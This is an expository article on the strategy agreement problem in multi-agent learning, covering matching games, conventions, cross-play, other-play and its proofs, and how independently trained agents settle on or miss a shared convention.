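# The strategy agreement problem: why agents that learn independently can fail to settle on the same convention

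## What strategy agreement means and when it arises

Strategy agreement is the task of getting all the agents in a group to choose the same one of several equally good joint strategies. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. The usual example is traffic, where a country's drivers can all keep left or all keep right. Either works, but a driver who has learned one is a danger where everyone else follows the other. Philosophers have studied such problems to explain conventions like money and language. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, treat them as questions about equilibria. Since the 1990s, researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have also studied them. In that field, several programs learn by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward.

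### Two agents and two levers

In the smallest case, two agents each pull one of two levers once, at the same time and without talking. Each receives 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 if they do not. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 pulls left | Agent 2 pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 pulls left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 pulls right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a matching game, also called a symmetric pure coordination game, all agents receive 1 if they choose the same option and 0 otherwise.

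An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given what it has observed. The lever-pullers have nothing to observe, so each policy comes down to one number, the probability of pulling left. Write p for agent 1's number and q for agent 2's. The agents match if both pull left, which happens with probability pq, or if both pull right, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Each therefore expects to earn

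pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. For a fixed q, agent 1 earns q by pulling left and 1 − q by pulling right. It should therefore always pull left if q is above 1/2 and always pull right if q is below 1/2, and its choice makes no difference if q is exactly 1/2. The same reasoning applies to agent 2. This gives three equilibria: both agents always pull left, both always pull right, or both toss a fair coin. The first two are worth 1 to each agent, and the third is worth 1/2.

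The coin-tossing equilibrium is fragile. If agent 2 drifts to pulling left 51 times in 100, agent 1 does best to pull left every time. But it is the only one of the three equilibria that treats the levers alike, which matters because the game has a symmetry, a relabelling of actions, observations and states that leaves the game unchanged. Here, swapping "left" and "right" throughout gives the same payoff table. To earn more than 1/2, the agents need symmetry breaking, which means they must settle on the same option from several that the rules of the game do not distinguish. Knowing the payoffs perfectly does not help them choose, because the payoffs are the same for both levers. People often coordinate by using a focal point, an option that stands out to all parties because of its name, position or shared background, but a payoff table alone contains none. Guessing works less well with more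 levers. With ten, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two strangers who pick at random can expect only 1/10.

### Learning, self-play and cross-play

Suppose now that the agents have to learn their policies. An independent learner is an agent that updates its own policy from its own experience and does not control or read the policies of others. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, use the term a little more narrowly, for a learner that also ignores what its partner does. Their learner keeps an estimate Q of what each action is worth. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward:

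Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)),

where λ, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 for the left lever rises to 0.55 after a match and falls to 0.45 after a miss.

If both agents keep pulling at random, each agent's estimates for both levers settle near half the prize. Chance will leave each agent slightly favouring one lever, but they may favour different ones. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, pairs coordinated quickly once the agents began to pull the lever with the higher estimate more often, and each of the two equilibria came up in about half of the 100 trials.

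One complete course of training, called a run, may end with both agents pulling left, and the next with both pulling right. The self-play score, which is the return when agents play with the partners they were trained with, is a perfect 1 in both runs. The cross-play score is the return when agents from separate runs are paired. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) computes it by having the two agents play in both role assignments, in case the roles differ, and averaging the returns. For a left-pulling run and a right-pulling run, the cross-play score is 0.

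If a share s of runs settles on left and the rest settle on right, two agents from different runs match with probability s² + (1 − s)². That is 1/2 when the runs split evenly and 0.82 when nine in ten go left. So a common bias in the training method can produce a fairly high cross-play score among agents that never agreed on a convention, and the score may fall when the partner comes from a different method. For this reason, some researchers also pair agents trained by different learning algorithms, a test that *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) calls inter-algorithm cross-play.

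Self-play and cross-play scores are most informative together. Agents that choose at random have a cross-play score of 1/2, and so, on average, do agents that learn fixed conventions that can differ between training runs. In self-play, the random agents still score 1/2 because they have learned nothing, while the others score 1 because they have learned to coordinate perfectly with partners from their own run.

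### Conventions

Two agents that always pull left are following a convention. A convention is one of several workable joint patterns of behaviour, and each agent follows it because it expects the others to. The modern form of the idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way, and wants everyone to conform as long as no more than one person fails to. There must also be an alternative regularity, impossible to follow at the same time, that people would want everyone to follow on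 the same condition. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

"Always pull left" and "always pull right" are alternative conventions. Tossing a coin is a Nash equilibrium but not a convention. Every policy earns 1/2 against a coin-tosser, so a coin-tosser has no reason to care whether its partner conforms.

Trained programs do not fit one part of the definition well. A lever-puller with p fixed at 1 need not represent what its partner expects, or know that the right lever would have worked as well. In 1975 the philosopher Tyler Burge raised an objection to Lewis that helps here. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned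 a different one with about the same effort. On Burge's view, a convention can be arbitrary without anyone knowing that it is. Programs can have conventions in that sense, and "expected" then means only that each policy fits the behaviour its partner showed in training.

Lewis's definition describes a convention that a population already follows, but it doesn't explain how the population came to follow that convention rather than a rival one. That question is an instance of what game theorists call equilibrium selection, the problem of which equilibrium players reach when a game has several.

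### Where the term comes from

Computer scientists encountered the problem of equilibrium selection when they gave each member of a team its own policy. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), Craig Boutilier described a general model of several agents acting together in a changing world. He asked how to make their individual policies fit together, and called this the coordination problem. In a 2021 working note, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues list "Pareto selection problem" and "pure coordination problem" as other names for the fully cooperative case.

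Boutilier considered three remedies, which he and Claus restated in 1998: communication, convention and learning. With communication, one lever-puller would announce "left" before pulling. That works only if the other understands the announcement, and a shared signal is itself a convention. With convention, a designer imposes a rule in advance, such as "take the lever with the lowest number". The designer needs authority over every agent, and the agents need to number the levers the same way. With learning, the agents play repeatedly until they settle on matching choices. This requires no prior agreement about levers, but the agents must have their partner present while they learn.

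The term "strategy agreement" is much more recent. In *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*, which first circulated in 2023, Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2024) divided coordination into two tasks. The first, strategy agreement, is choosing one joint strategy from several. The second, strategy fine-tuning, is adjusting the agents' behaviours to one another after that choice. For example, a robot arm with two joints, each controlled by its own agent, can reach most targets by bending either clockwise or counter-clockwise. Choosing the bend is strategy agreement, and finding the forces at each joint that bring the fingertip onto the target is strategy fine-tuning. The lever game has no second task, because once both agents aim at the left lever they have nothing left to adjust. The game is trivial, but this makes it a useful test of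 strategy agreement on its own.

Barde and colleagues present their notion of coordination as closest to Boutilier's, and Barde's doctoral thesis, *Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), credits Boutilier with the two-option payoff table. Barde presents the division of coordination into two tasks, strategy agreement and fine-tuning, as new. One reason to take the division seriously is that the two tasks need different solutions. A single controller that moves all the agents has no strategy agreement problem, since it chooses for the whole team, yet Barde found that such controllers could still do poorly at fine-tuning when they had only old data to learn from.

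### Learning together, learning from a record, meeting later

The difficulty of strategy agreement depends largely on what experience the agents have of one another while they learn. The literature covers three situations, and results from one often do not carry over to the others.

Agents that learn while playing with each other often settle on the same lever, because each agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns, and a small accidental preference can grow. Suppose agent 1 has drifted to pulling left 55% of the time. Agent 2 then gets an average reward of 0.55 from left and 0.45 from right, so it shifts towards left, which raises the value of left for agent 1. Stastny and colleagues observe that, since either lever will do, the pair needs only the opportunity to converge. The process needs some randomness to start. Claus and Boutilier discuss a learner that always chooses the best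 reply to how often its partner has taken each action in the past. The guarantee that it will reach an equilibrium in simple cooperative games assumes that it picks at random when two replies are equally good.

Agents that learn from the same fixed record of past play often fail to settle on the same convention, because their policies change while the record doesn't, and neither can observe which option the other now favors. This is called offline learning, and researchers use it where live practice would be dangerous or expensive. In a record of 1,000 rounds where two players each chose between two levers by tossing a coin, all four combinations of pulls would appear about 250 times each. A learner could reconstruct the entire payoff table from this record and still have no reason to prefer either lever. More data of the same kind would not change that. Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026),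 in *CODA*, trace the failure to missing co-adaptation. Each learner works out its best reply to what its partner did in the record, but it needs a reply to its partner's policy as that policy changes. Barde and colleagues found the failure even in the two-option matching game. A shared rule such as "pull whichever lever the record shows more often" would fix this case, but the convention would then come from the designers rather than from the agents' learning.

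Agents trained separately often fail to coordinate when they meet, because each training run breaks the symmetry by chance, independently of the others. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from several firms that meet in traffic. They call the task zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a separately trained partner at the first meeting, with no time to adapt. If the partners could keep playing and adjust, they would be learning together again. The designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, as long as it is not specific to the game, but they may not exchange policies. Agreement becomes less likely as the number of agents grows. If ten agents come from ten separate runs, and each run is equally likely to settle on either of two levers, all ten match with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512.

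Many proposed methods for zero-shot coordination try to stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions during training. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that when the options remain symmetric, removing the arbitrary conventions does not determine what the agents should coordinate on instead. In the lever game, the agents are left choosing at random.

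### Neighbouring problems

Strategy agreement involves no conflict of interest. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes bargaining problems, in which players prefer different equilibria, from pure coordination problems, in which players do not mind which equilibrium they get.

The strategy agreement problem also differs from the problem of reaching the better of two equilibria. In the stag hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters earn 2 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hare earns 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after stag alone earns 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, but the hunters can tell from the payoffs that the first is better. They may still hunt hare to avoid the risk of hunting stag alone, whereas the lever-pullers have no safe option.

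The two problems can occur in one game. Claus and Boutilier studied a penalty game in which two agents each have three options. The agents receive 10 if they match on the first or third option and 2 if they match on the middle one, but they receive a penalty if one chooses the first and the other chooses the third. When the penalty is as heavy as 100, agents that begin by exploring at random almost always end up at the middle option. Early on, they have not yet agreed on which of the two better options to use, so they mix them often enough that both give a negative reward on average.

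## Proofs about what agents can agree on without shared labels

Agents that cannot choose based on payoffs may still agree if they share something else, such as names for the levers or a memory of earlier rounds. Several proofs show how much this shared information helps, and the simplest starts with agents that have none.

### The limit for a single round

Suppose each agent in a matching game with n options has private names for the options. The option agent 1 calls "A" may be the one agent 2 calls "C", and neither agent can tell. One way to model this is to shuffle each agent's names independently, with every order equally likely.

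Agent 2 can follow any policy. It may always pull "A", or it may pull "A" seven times in ten and "B" otherwise. Each label is equally likely to refer to any of the n levers, so the lever agent 2 pulls is equally likely to be any of them. Whichever lever agent 1 pulls, agent 2 pulls the same one with probability 1/n.

That is the best the pair can do, and also the worst. A cleverer policy makes no difference, because the shuffle cancels any preference for a name. With N agents, the first agent's lever becomes the target, and each of the other N − 1 agents hits it independently with probability 1/n. The whole group therefore matches with probability

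(1/n)^(N−1) = n^(−(N−1)).

Three agents facing ten levers all match once in 100 tries on average.

The argument applies to agents that choose once, at the same time and without exchanging messages, from options that differ only in their private names. If any of these conditions fails, the agents may be able to do better.

### Why identical agents can still match

The 1/n limit comes from symmetry between the options. In a matching game, symmetry between the agents doesn't prevent them from choosing the same option. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, receive the same list of levers in the same order. They will always pull the same lever, whatever rule the program uses to pick one.

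The copies would fail if the task were to choose differently. Two identical robots that must leave a room by different doors will both head for the same door, even if the doors are clearly numbered. They need some difference between themselves, such as serial numbers. In a matching game, agents instead need to recognise the same difference between the options.

So identical agents fail to match only if their labels differ or if they break ties by separate chance events. The second case behaves quite unlike the first. Suppose the agents share names for the levers, and each draws a lever independently from the same distribution, with probability pᵢ for lever i. They match with probability

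p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

This sum is smallest when every pᵢ equals 1/n, which makes it 1/n. Agents that share labels and a distribution therefore match with probability at least 1/n. Agents without shared labels match with probability exactly 1/n, whatever their biases. Agents that share labels but have opposite biases can match less often than that. For example, if one pulls left nine times in ten and the other pulls right nine times in ten, they match only 18% of the time.

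Separate chance events can make two training runs of the same program end differently. A random seed is the number that starts a program's stream of random choices. Runs with different seeds may settle on different levers, but runs with the same seed settle on the same lever if everything else is also the same.

### What a shared ordering or a shared signal adds

Boutilier's remedy, a convention fixed in advance, relies on shared labels. His lexicographic rule assumes that all agents know the same ranking of the agents and the same ranking of each agent's actions. The agents list the joint actions that are best for the team and choose the one that comes first in dictionary order. In the lever game this is (1, 1), so both agents take the lowest-numbered lever and match every time. The two robots' best joint actions are (door 1, door 2) and (door 2, door 1). Of these, (door 1, door 2) comes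 first in dictionary order, so the higher-ranked robot takes door 1. The ranking of the agents makes no difference in the lever game, but the robots need it to determine whose door is listed first in each pair.

Agents can coordinate with much less than a full ordering. Suppose two agents have no shared numbering for ten levers, but both can see that three are red and seven are blue. If both choose at random among the red levers, they match with probability 1/3. If only one lever is red, they can match every time by choosing it.

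Agents can also use a shared random signal. If both agents see the same coin toss and have agreed to pull the left lever on heads and the right lever on tails, they match every time, yet use both levers equally often over many games. Two agents that toss separate coins also use the levers equally often, but they match only half the time.

The signal helps only if it connects to the options in a way both agents understand. With private names, a rule such as "pull A on heads" leaves the chance of a match at 1/n, because the shuffling argument applies separately to heads and to tails. A lamp that lights up above one lever works better, since both agents can see which lever it marks. With ten levers, "pull the lit one" picks out a single lever, while "pull an unlit one" leaves nine. With two levers, "pull the unlit one" also picks out a single lever, so the agents still have to choose between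 the two rules, and they never match if one follows the lamp and the other avoids it.

### The ten-lever game

A different payoff can set one option apart without shared labels. Hu and colleagues changed their ten-lever game by lowering the prize on one lever from 1 to 0.9 and leaving the other nine at 1. Agents that aim for the larger prize can't tell those nine levers apart, so they must guess, and each has an expected payoff of 1/9, or about 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they are certain to get 0.9.

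Could a mixture do better? Suppose each agent pulls the odd lever with probability x and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. Each then expects

0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9.

This curve is U-shaped in x, so it is highest at either x = 0 or x = 1. If the odd lever pays v instead of 0.9, always pulling it earns v and always guessing among the others earns 1/9, so the odd lever is the better choice when v is above 1/9. With only three levers, two paying 1 and one paying v, v would need to be above 1/2.

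Hu and colleagues ran a small simulation of the game. Agents trained by ordinary self-play earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained by other-play, the method the paper proposes, chose the odd lever and earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

The case for choosing the odd lever, which gives a reward of 0.9, assumes that the partner is also preparing to meet a stranger and that the levers have no shared numbering. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would instead guess among the nine levers that give 1. Self-play agents never pull the odd lever, so pulling it would earn nothing, while a guess would earn 1/9 on average. If the levers had shared numbers, two agents could agree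 on the first lever that gives 1 and each get 1 instead of 0.9.

### Other-play and its proof

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which Hu and colleagues assume is given. Φ denotes the set of these symmetries, and each φ in Φ is a relabelling of the game. Applying φ to a policy π gives a policy φ(π) that behaves the same way under the new labels. If π pulls lever 3 and φ relabels lever 3 as lever 7, then φ(π) pulls lever 7.

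Let J(π¹, π²) be the expected return when agent 1 follows π¹ and agent 2 follows π². Self-play training looks for the pair of policies π = (π¹, π²) that makes J(π¹, π²) as large as possible. Other-play maximises a different quantity,

J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where E_φ is the average over all the relabellings in Φ, each with equal weight. An agent is thus preparing for a partner that plays the same kind of policy but may have broken the symmetries differently.

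In the ten-lever game, Φ contains 9! = 362,880 relabellings, one for each way of shuffling the nine good levers. The policy pair "both pull lever 3" has a self-play return of 1. A random relabelling leaves the partner on lever 3 one time in nine, so the pair's other-play value is 1/9. No relabelling moves the odd lever, because its payoff differs from the others, so "both pull the odd lever" returns 0.9 in both self-play and other-play.

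Why should an average over relabellings predict what happens when strangers meet? The proof uses two facts about symmetries. If both agents' policies undergo the same relabelling, the return stays the same:

J(π¹, π²) = J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)) for every φ in Φ.

The other fact is that taking every relabelling in Φ and following each with one fixed relabelling from Φ gives back the whole of Φ, just in a different order. (A shuffled pack of cards is no less random after one more fixed rearrangement.)

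Now draw two relabellings, φ₁ and φ₂, independently and at random. Because relabelling both agents together changes nothing,

J_OP(π) = E[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²)))].

For any given φ₁, the combination of φ₂ followed by φ₁ is spread over Φ just as evenly as φ₂ alone. One can therefore replace the combination by φ₂:

J_OP(π) = E[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²))].

On the right-hand side, each agent has scrambled its own policy independently. This describes two designers who use the same training method but have no common labels. The other-play value is the reward two such agents would get when paired, and a designer can compute it alone.

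Hu and colleagues then consider learning rules, which take a game as input and produce a policy. If the game comes without labels, a learning rule cannot produce π more often than any relabelled version of π, so it must produce all the versions equally often. Other-play selects the π whose versions give the highest return when mixed evenly. Hu and colleagues conclude that two designers who both use other-play are in a "meta-equilibrium", in which neither can gain by switching learning rules alone, and that no meta-equilibrium gives a higher return.

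Neither designer can gain by changing rules alone, by an argument that works whenever interchangeable players share one payoff. Suppose both designers use the best rule that they could both use, and suppose one of them could raise the payoff by switching to another rule. Then let each switch independently with some small probability ε. Exactly one of them switches with probability close to 2ε, which raises the payoff. Both switch with probability ε², which is too small to cancel that gain when ε is small enough. Switching with probability ε would therefore be a better common rule than the best one, which is a contradiction.

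In every training episode, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game, so existing learning algorithms need few changes. Hu and colleagues also applied the method to the card game Hanabi, where it raised cross-play scores.

### Two optimal policies that do not fit together

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The proof covers two agents that learn relabelled versions of the same policy, but not a game in which two quite different policies both have the highest other-play value, because separate runs may then learn different ones.

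One example is the two-stage lever game, in which two agents each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. In each round they receive 1 if they match and −1 if they miss, and before the second round each sees what the other pulled. In the first round they can only guess, so their average reward is 0. If they miss, they guess again. If they match, they both know which lever they pulled, and they can either both pull it again (the "repeat" policy) or both move to the other lever (the "switch" policy). The other lever is just as easy to identify because there is only one.

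Each policy has an expected return of 1/2 when both agents follow it. The agents match in the first round half the time and are then certain to score 1 in the second, and all other payoffs average to 0. Treutlein and colleagues prove that both policies are optimal under other-play. But if a repeater meets a switcher, every first-round match leads to a second-round miss, and the expected return falls to −1/2. If training runs split evenly between the two policies, agents from different runs would average 0, no better than agents that guess in both rounds.

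Symmetry between the agents also matters in this game. After a first-round miss, the rule "both go to agent 1's lever" would guarantee a match, but only if the agents agree on which of them is agent 1. Treutlein and colleagues broaden Hu and colleagues' definition of symmetry so that a relabelling may also swap the agents. The agents then can't use this rule and have to guess.

Treutlein and colleagues propose fixing this with other-play with tie-breaking. All designers use the same function to rank the policies tied for the highest other-play value, and each keeps the policy that ranks first. The function must rank a single policy first and must not depend on labels. It could favour policies whose actions are more strongly correlated, which would select "repeat". They prove that, with such a function, the method is optimal for agents without shared labels, and that designers who all use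 it are in a Nash equilibrium. In the two-stage lever game, the method achieves the full 1/2.

In their practical version, each designer trains several policies by other-play and scores them with an untrained neural network. The network's weights are random, but all the designers generate them from the same seed, so the same history of play gets the same arbitrary score. Before scoring, the method replaces each name with a number based on the order in which it first appears. "Left, left" and "right, right" both become "0, 0", while "left, right" becomes "0, 1". The scores can then distinguish repeating from switching without referring to left or right.

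Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies on this game and sorted them into ten sets of 32, with each set representing one designer. Other-play alone produced repeaters and switchers about equally well, and pairs from different runs often clashed. Choosing a policy from each set by the shared score brought cross-play close to the theoretical optimum. A designer needs several policies to choose from because a single run may not produce the top-ranked kind. If each run is equally likely to yield a repeater or a switcher, a set of four lacks the top-ranked kind with probability 1/16, and a set of 32 almost never lacks it.

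The inventors of this method proved that it is optimal but rejected it as an answer to zero-shot coordination. It relies on a shared random seed, which is a convention agreed in advance, and the task was meant to exclude such conventions. They concluded that the formal problem was at fault, since its best solution depended on an arbitrary agreement that nobody had meant to allow.

In the asymmetric lever game, the agents play the two lever rounds, and then agent 1 alone has an extra task in a third round. This task makes the agents distinguishable, so after a miss in the first round, one can stay put while the other switches levers, and they are sure to match. This earns 2 in total, compared with 1.5 if they guess again after a miss. But the extra task gives no good reason to choose one agent over the other as the one to switch. Treutlein and colleagues think that strangers should randomise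 in this situation, yet no optimal solution to the formal problem would do so, because randomising scores lower.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest a different set of rules for the task. Designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not on random seeds, parameters or code, and each must build the algorithm separately. A preference for simple policies might count as a high-level idea, and it would favour "repeat" over "switch". Treutlein and colleagues concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave a formal version to later work.

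Defining symmetry differently does not easily avoid the difficulty. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of equilibrium selection whose solution must treat symmetric options alike. Treutlein and colleagues applied it to a two-round game with ten levers. The theory allows the levers to be relabelled differently in each round, so the agents cannot identify the lever they both pulled last time and must guess in both rounds. Their expected score is −0.8 per round, or −1.6 in total. Other-play uses one relabelling for the whole game, so the agents can repeat a successful choice, and their expected total is −0.7. Repeating is better than switching in this game because agents that switch must choose among nine other levers. With only two levers, switching works as well as repeating, so other-play permits an arbitrary choice between them.

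### How earlier rounds help

Economists had studied agents without common labels long before this. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) asked how two players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game. Their central idea is that players can use precedents as focal points, because options that were alike at the start may have different histories after a round.

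Goyal and Janssen's *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (1996) sets out the assumptions behind the theory. Each player must treat options alike if it cannot tell them apart, and players whose positions are alike must follow the same strategy. The players use a strategy that earns them the most over the whole game among those that meet these conditions. Each player also sees what the other chose, remembers everything, and makes its random choices independently.

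With two options, the players can do no better than to toss a fair coin each round until they match. After a mismatch, each can stay or switch, and they match in the next round only if exactly one switches. If each stays with probability x, this happens with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most 1/2, reached at x = 1/2. The first match therefore comes in round 2 on average.

Three options turn out to be easier than two. The players match in the first round with probability 1/3. If they miss, they have used two different options, and the third is now the only one that neither has tried. Both take it, and they match in round 2 for certain. The expected round of the first match is

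(1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × 2 = 5/3.

This is the strategy that Goyal and Janssen quote from Haller and Crawford for the three-option game.

With ten options, a first-round miss leaves eight untried options, too many to search. The players do better to toss coins between the two they have used, which Treutlein and colleagues also find best for the second round of their ten-lever game. A match then takes two more rounds on average, so the expected round is

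(1/10) × 1 + (9/10) × (1 + 2) = 2.8.

The same calculation can be done for other numbers of options.

| Options | Best plan after a first-round miss | Expected round of first match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Toss coins between the two | 2 |
| 3 | Both take the unused option | 5/3, or about 1.67 |
| 4 | Toss coins between the two used options (some other plans are equally good) | 2.5 |
| 5 | Treat the three unused options as a new three-option game | 7/3, or about 2.33 |
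| 10 | Toss coins between the two used options | 2.8 |

With six or more options, the expected round of the first match is 3 − 2/n, which is always below 3. Players who ignored history and guessed at random each time would need n rounds on average. The table is for players who want to match as early as possible on average. Very impatient players with five options would instead toss a coin between the two used options, because that gives them a 1/2 chance of matching in the next round, while guessing among the three unused options gives them a 1/3 chance.

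These figures depend heavily on what the players can see. If there are three options and the players learn only whether they matched, then after a miss neither player knows which option the other chose, so neither can identify the unused one.

History can help larger groups too. Ten agents choosing at random between two levers almost never all match in the first round. But if everyone sees all the choices, they can tell the levers apart whenever the split is uneven. The agents split five to five with probability 252/1024, or about a quarter. Otherwise, all ten match by the second round if everyone joins the majority. Joining the minority would work equally well if everyone did it, so the agents again have to agree on how to use what they have seen.

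### Keeping a match once the players have found it

Goyal and Janssen made this objection to Haller and Crawford's theory 25 years before Treutlein and colleagues raised it against other-play. After two players match in the two-option game, they can keep matching if both repeat their choice or both alternate between the two options. Haller and Crawford mention both possibilities, but Goyal and Janssen reply that a player acting alone cannot know which one its partner has in mind. One player may repeat while the other alternates, and they then fail to match in the next round.

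Goyal and Janssen separate two ideas of rationality to show where the theory relies on an unstated assumption. A pair of strategies is collectively rational if no other pair would earn the players more. A player is individually rational, in what they call the extended sense, if it plays its part in some such pair. When only one such pair exists, individually rational players will play it. When there are several, each player may play its part in a different one. Haller and Crawford assume that the players arrive at an optimal pair together, and Goyal and Janssen argue that this moves the coordination problem to an earlier stage without solving it.

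The objection does not apply when there are three options. After players match in the first round, they cannot distinguish the two remaining options, so they cannot alternate between the matched option and "the other one". Players without common labels can therefore reach a lasting convention through reasoning alone. Goyal and Janssen find that four options, or six or more, create the same ambiguity as two.

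That is consistent with the finding that "repeat" is the only optimal policy in the two-round game with ten levers, because the games differ in length. Suppose the players miss in round 1 and then match in round 2 on one of the two levers they used. Both can identify the other used lever by its history, so from round 3 they could alternate between the two. The history that helps players find a match also gives them more ways to continue afterwards, but only if the game lasts beyond round 2.

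Even to repeat a choice, players must agree on when an option is the same as before, though they may have different names for it. Goyal and Janssen illustrate this by adapting a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman about words that apply to different things before and after a set time. One player calls the options TOP and BOTTOM, and the other calls them TOTTOM and BOP. TOTTOM refers to the top option until some date and to the bottom option afterwards, and BOP does the reverse. If the players match just before that date and both decide to do the same thing again after it, they will choose different options, and each may accuse the other of having changed. The example is far-fetched, but all the calculations for repeated play assume that players agree on which option is the same.

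Players might instead learn each other's habits. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, and update them by the rules of probability, eventually predict each other's play correctly, provided their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. The simplest way to ensure this is for each player to give positive probability to the strategy the partner actually uses, a condition known as a grain of truth.

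Goyal and Janssen show that coordination can fail when an agent's beliefs lack a grain of truth, meaning that they give zero probability to the partner's actual strategy. Suppose agent 2 always pulls right. Agent 1 believes that agent 2 may pull right for any finite number of rounds, but gives zero probability to it doing so forever. With suitable odds, agent 1 thinks before every round that agent 2 will probably switch to left. It therefore pulls left every time, and the two never match, however many times agent 2 has pulled right. There are uncountably many possible strategies, and an agent can give positive probability to only countably many of them, so most beliefs lack the grain of truth. Goyal and Janssen conclude that agents who start with suitable beliefs already share a convention about which strategies are worth considering.

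Correct beliefs do not guarantee that agents will match. Under Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play leads to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game as a whole, and in one such equilibrium both players choose by coin toss in every round.

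## Models and simulations of agents that learn by playing each other

The proofs about shared labels and shared history concern agents that reason out the best joint plan. Most learning programs simply adjust to their latest results. When two such programs practise together, their choices usually end up matching, and the lever game is small enough to show exactly how this happens.

### Gradient learning in the lever game

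Call the left lever A and the right lever B, and let x and y be the probabilities that agent 1 and agent 2 pull A. Both agents earn

R(x, y) = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, change a policy in the direction that raises the return fastest. Agent 1 controls only x and agent 2 controls only y, so the slopes that matter are

∂R/∂x = 2y − 1 and ∂R/∂y = 2x − 1.

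Agent 1's slope depends only on how often agent 2 pulls A. If agent 2 pulls A more than half the time, agent 1 learns to pull A more often, and otherwise agent 1 learns to pull B more often.

Both slopes are zero when x and y are 1/2, so a pair that starts exactly there has no slope to follow. But this point is a saddle, so the return rises in some directions and falls in others. If both agents move to 0.6, the return rises from 0.5 to 0.52, but if one moves to 0.6 and the other to 0.4, it falls to 0.48.

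Now let both agents take steps of size η along their slopes. Write s = x + y − 1 for the pair's joint leaning towards A, and d = x − y for the difference between the agents. One step turns these into

s ← (1 + 2η)s and d ← (1 − 2η)d.

The joint leaning s grows at every step and the difference shrinks. Since s never changes sign, every pair that starts above the line x + y = 1 ends with both agents pulling A, and every pair that starts below it ends with both pulling B.

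Even when one agent starts with a strong habit, the outcome also depends on where the other agent starts. Suppose agent 1 starts by pulling A 90% of the time. If agent 2 starts at 20%, the two probabilities sum to 1.1 and both agents end at A, although agent 1 first drifts down to about 76% while agent 2 catches up. If agent 2 starts at 5%, the sum is 0.95 and both end at B.

Tiny initial differences are enough. With η at 0.05, s grows by a tenth per step, so a leaning of one in a thousand becomes a full convention in about 73 steps. A leaning of one in a million takes about 145. Only a pair that starts exactly on the line slides to the coin-tossing equilibrium, and any noise in the rewards knocks it off. (A bonus for random behaviour, called entropy regularisation, slows the growth of s.)

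If each agent starts at an independent random probability, half of all pairs start on each side of the line, so separate runs split evenly between the conventions. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, point out that a proof of convergence near stable equilibria does not establish which equilibrium the agents reach. That depends on the basin of attraction they start in, meaning the set of starting points that lead to a given equilibrium. Their method adds a term to each agent's gradient that accounts for how its behaviour affects what its partners learn. In the stag hunt, this made agents more likely to enter the basin of the cooperative equilibrium. The lever game has no better equilibrium to aim for, because its two conventions are equally good and their basins are equally large.

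### One policy for both agents

Suppose instead that both agents use one policy, so x = y. The return becomes x² + (1 − x)², with slope 4x − 2, and the coin toss (x = 0.5) now gives the lowest return. A shared policy that starts at 0.51 climbs to 1, and one that starts at 0.49 falls to 0. The agents cannot disagree because they have only one number to learn. They are no longer independent learners, but many designers train teams this way, partly because it saves computation.

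In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) studied teams of interchangeable agents that share a policy and a payoff. They proved that if no small change to the shared policy would raise the payoff, no single agent can raise it by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs, however large the change. This is because if one agent could gain by switching, all of them could gain by switching with a small probability. The same reasoning applies to designers who use other-play.

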